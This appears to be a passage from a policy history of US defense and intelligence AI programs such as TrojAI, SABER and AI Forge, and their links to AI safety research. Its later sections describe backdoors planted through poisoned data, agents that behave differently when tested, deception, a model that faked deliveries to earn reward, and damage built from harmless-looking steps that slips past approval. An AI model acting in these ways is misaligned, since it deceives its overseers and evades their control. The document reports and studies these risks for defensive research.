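The arguments also differ from those made for aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four ways to argue that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. Its developer could argue that the system is too weak to cause one, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. Aircraft also have safeguards, such as brakes and monitors, but a manufacturer would not argue that an airliner is incapable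 of crashing.

OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, applies safety cases to training. Somebody then has to argue that training is safe before anyone can test the model it will produce, a difficulty that engineers of a finished vehicle do not face.

The safety case is much older than DARPA's program. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and British law soon required it. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed a standard way to diagram a safety case's claims and evidence. Assured Autonomy's engineers and AI safety researchers both drew on this tradition, so their work would look alike even if neither group knew of the other.

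The case for a link is stronger for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. They propose building AI systems with three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does.

Co-author Clark Barrett had helped develop Reluplex and Marabou, and co-author Sanjit Seshia led a Berkeley group that analyzed Boeing's taxiing aircraft in the Assured Autonomy program. The link is documented, but both men had worked on verification before the program began. The new proposal is also far more ambitious. Engineers know the equations that describe an aircraft's movements well, but nobody has comparable equations for how a company or a government will react to an AI system's advice.

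### How strong the links are

| Safety research | Program | Grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues on backdoors | TrojAI | Plausible | Similar proposals, a year after TrojAI's tests began |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | TrojAI | Documented | The organizers credit TrojAI, and its researchers were among the winners |
| Interpretability competition of 2024 | TrojAI | Documented | TrojAI's testers entered it |
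| *Sleeper Agents* | TrojAI | Plausible | A similar method, with the 2022 challenge as a possible route |
| Adaptive attacks on language models | GARD | Only similar | The researchers had used the method on images independently of GARD |
| Locating facts in language models | XAI | Documented | An acknowledgement and a shared author |
| Mechanistic interpretability in general | XAI | Only similar | Olah defined it in contrast to saliency maps |
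| Safety cases for frontier AI | Assured Autonomy | Only similar | Both come from older safety engineering |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Assured Autonomy | Documented | Shared authors |

Ideas also moved from safety research into the programs. Reese and colleagues cite Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents and the 2024 interpretability competition, and they discuss trojans from the viewpoint of mechanistic interpretability in part of their report. By the end of the program, IARPA's TrojAI testers had also tried sparse autoencoders, which became popular, largely among people worried about catastrophe, after Anthropic published promising results with them in 2023.

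## Government programs after TrojAI and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Six months before TrojAI's first round on large language models, IARPA was recruiting researchers for BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), a separate program on what can go wrong with these models. In *BENGAL Program Overview*, the program's manager, McKinnon (2023), told bidders that threats and vulnerabilities were preventing the safe adoption of language models.

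The intelligence agencies wanted the models to summarize information in many languages. According to IARPA's *BENGAL BAA Technical Description Draft*, such applications had to credit the original sources and avoid errors, unwarranted bias and toxic language. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize fifty foreign news reports, and the summary attributes a claim about troop movements to a ministry that never made it. The analyst may then pass on a false report, even though nobody has attacked the model or planted anything in it.

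IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (November 2023) asked each team to choose one or more subject areas, classify the ways a model could fail there, and write software that would work like a virus scanner. Such a scanner is harder to test than a TrojAI detector because, when nobody has planted the fault, testers must first work out what the model should have done. The solicitation also asked for ways to "work resiliently with imperfect models", which means accepting that a model has faults and limiting the harm they do.

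IARPA has since changed how it describes BENGAL. In December 2023, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) described the program's aim as understanding the "biases, threats and vulnerabilities" of language models. The current page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, omits "biases" from that sentence, although the program's name still includes "bias". When IARPA's director, Rick Muller, announced the research teams, he described their subjects as bias and hallucinations (invented facts), according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program*. The new wording is weak evidence that the research has changed, because an agency can reword a web page more easily than it can change a research contract.

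In May 2025, Edwards (2025) reported that Muller planned to make language models a major focus of IARPA's next program on AI security.

### SABER: attacks outside the laboratory

DARPA took a different approach in 2025 with Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Researchers had shown many times that they could fool AI systems, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could look inside the model. DARPA concluded that these results did not necessarily show how well the attacks would work in a military operation. A soldier who tapes a printed patch to a truck may not know which model the enemy's drone uses, or from what height and in what light its camera will film the patch.

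DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, asked for tools to help a red team assess autonomous ground and air systems. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. SABER therefore funds attacks, whereas GARD funded defenses. Bastian (2025) presented the plan to bidders in March 2025.

Bidders then sent DARPA dozens of questions. One answer in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) ruled out language models. The program covers "discriminative" AI, such as a system that sorts vehicles in a camera image into types. Another answer allowed attacks on the software environment in which a model runs. SABER's red team can therefore try to break into a vehicle's computer, which partly answers the old objection that an enemy who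 can do so has no need for an adversarial example.

SABER has the same purpose as GARD, which is to protect military users from an enemy. The wider field had turned to language models since DARPA's first programs, but the army still had many systems that only classify images.

### The Action Plan's request

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which called for DARPA to lead a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

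The plan's reason was that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. According to the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other fields "where lives are at stake". The same part of the plan proposed hackathons, in which outside experts would attack government AI systems and report what they found.

Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, welcomed the DARPA program but wanted it to cover more subjects that industry neglects, such as how AI agents affect one another. DARPA later included that subject, though others may have suggested it too.

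The agencies named the program AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to a June report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which lists five research challenges each for interpretability, control and robustness. Several of these challenges continue the work of the earlier programs.

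| Earlier program | What it studied | What AI Forge asks for |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | Explanations that help users know when to trust a system | Explanations that identify what inside a model caused a decision, and automatic explanations that software keeps checking |
| Assured Autonomy | Evidence that a machine with learned parts is safe | Tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in use, as evidence for an assurance case |
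| GARD | Defenses against deceptive inputs | Defenses against an attacking AI that makes thousands of attempts a second and learns from them |
| TrojAI | Trojans in finished models | Ways to limit the harm from poisoned training data that nobody can find |

The largest change since TrojAI is in how DARPA approaches backdoors. It now thinks that nobody can guarantee clean data for a model trained on much of the internet, and that a small, fixed number of doctored files may be enough to plant a backdoor. It therefore wants training methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects.

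Most of the control challenges have no close predecessor among the four programs. One of these challenges is about sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do and which data it can reach. DARPA wants their designers to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. A person cannot approve every action. If an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all takes five hours. If only ten of the actions could do serious damage, approving just those takes five minutes, and the rest can be spot-checked later. But someone must first identify the dangerous actions correctly, and an agent might do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

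Another challenge is testing. DARPA warns that a capable agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, and that average scores are a poor guide to rare disasters. An agent that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 tests without such a failure. In 50,000 real tasks, it would fail catastrophically about five times. DARPA wants better ways to estimate such risks, including tests that deliberately disrupt the agent's surroundings.

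### Money promised, projects still to come

DARPA (2026) invited universities to describe their capabilities and accepted responses between June 1 and June 22. Matthew Marge, the program manager, had written to them about projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses.

The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition. The rules appear in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on a website that a contractor operates for the program. A university may submit only one short proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university with several strong groups has to choose between them. In the first round, a one-year project could cost at most $1.5 million. That is within the yearly range that Gunning had offered XAI's teams, but those teams could plan for four years. One year leaves little time to hire a doctoral student and is too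 short to train one.

The site lists 129 institutions, including six of the seven universities that worked on TrojAI's research teams (Boston University is not listed). Being listed shows an interest in the program but does not mean a university has won anything.

The published procedure ends with a demonstration to AI Forge's governing council and does not mention an independent test and evaluation team like TrojAI's. CAISI could fill that role, since its parent institute ran TrojAI's test server. Without such a team, AI Forge could repeat XAI's problem, where each team chose its own experiments and nobody could compare the results.

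NSF had said the forum of universities, companies and agencies behind the projects would start in the summer of 2026. In late August the website listed no active projects or published results, and in October DARPA's page still described the forum in the future tense. The government had therefore acted on the Action Plan's request within a year, but mostly by consulting people and asking for proposals.

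### IARPA in a shrinking office

IARPA is listed among AI Forge's government sponsors, but its position is less secure than DARPA's. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would cut the office's staff by about 40 percent and its budget by more than $700 million a year, according to PBS's *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*.

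The cuts continued in 2026. The office had about 2,000 employees in early 2025 and little more than half as many by July 2026, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Later that month the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent staff reduction while a fifth round of dismissals was under way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

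These figures cover the whole office and do not show how many people IARPA lost. IARPA's budget is also unclear. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists a request of $81.9 billion for national intelligence as a whole, but most of the details are in a classified annex.

IARPA was still starting programs, however. In April 2026 it announced five that use AI to extract information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online videos (IARPA, 2026). None matches the security program Muller had described a year earlier. IARPA also had a new director, Russell Miller, who wanted it to be the "front door" for new technology in the intelligence agencies. In July it opened an online marketplace where companies, academics and individual developers can offer solutions to the agencies' problems (IARPA,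 2026). IARPA may still fund research on the faults of AI, but publicly it was emphasizing what AI can do for intelligence work.

### New words or new reasons?

In 2019 the agencies mainly worried about enemies and unreliable machines, while some private donors feared systems whose own goals might go wrong. Government documents now discuss such systems too. TrojAI's final report, by Reese and colleagues, names deceptive behavior in agents and "treacherous turn" behavior as subjects for research. The program's testers also tested whether such a turn would develop by itself, without a saboteur, which went beyond TrojAI's original subject.

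DARPA's AI Forge report goes further and raises many of the same concerns as AI safety researchers. It calls for research on "goal misspecification", in which the training reward does not capture what people want, as with the supply model that faked deliveries to earn points. The report also warns of agents whose learned goals differ from their operators' intentions, asks testers to probe for deception, and looks ahead to keeping human control over "future, more capable AI systems".

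DARPA seems to have borrowed some of the vocabulary loosely. The report describes "goal misgeneralization" as a learned ability that works in training but fails in a new situation, whereas safety researchers usually mean that the system keeps its ability but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a town where the depot is always next to a fuel pump, then moves to a town where it is not. A robot that gets lost has lost an ability, while one that drives expertly to the fuel pump has misgeneralized its goal. The second robot is more dangerous because it is still competent.

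DARPA's stated purpose has changed much less than its vocabulary. The agency wants AI that the military can deploy with confidence, and it hopes AI Forge will speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. The report mentions catastrophic failures but never human extinction. Eight AI companies helped choose the challenges, and some of the new terms may have come from those companies.

Changes in the technology could also explain the new language. TrojAI's first image classifiers had no goals to hide, but by 2026 the military wanted to use agents that make plans and operate software. An official who cared only about winning wars would also want to know whether such an agent might deceive its commander, so DARPA's interest in deception does not show that it has adopted the catastrophic-risk motive.

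Cases where safety conflicts with usefulness are more revealing. A system that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to a new threat, but an enemy can also corrupt it gradually through the data it learns from. In its report, DARPA judges that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make such systems secure. Someone mainly trying to prevent a catastrophe would probably have left open the possibility that the military should not use them.

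DARPA has probably widened the range of dangers it takes seriously while keeping its original purpose. The evidence is fairly good for official policy but does not show what individual officials believe.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have reason to be interested in AI Forge whatever DARPA's motives are. Marge's letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with these researchers, with a note calling the project a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. But DARPA's purpose will affect which results it counts as successes. For example, a safety researcher might accept a monitor that catches nearly every attempt at sabotage but also halts one harmless action in 20. DARPA has asked for monitors that do not disrupt fast-moving operations,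 and a commander might switch this one off.
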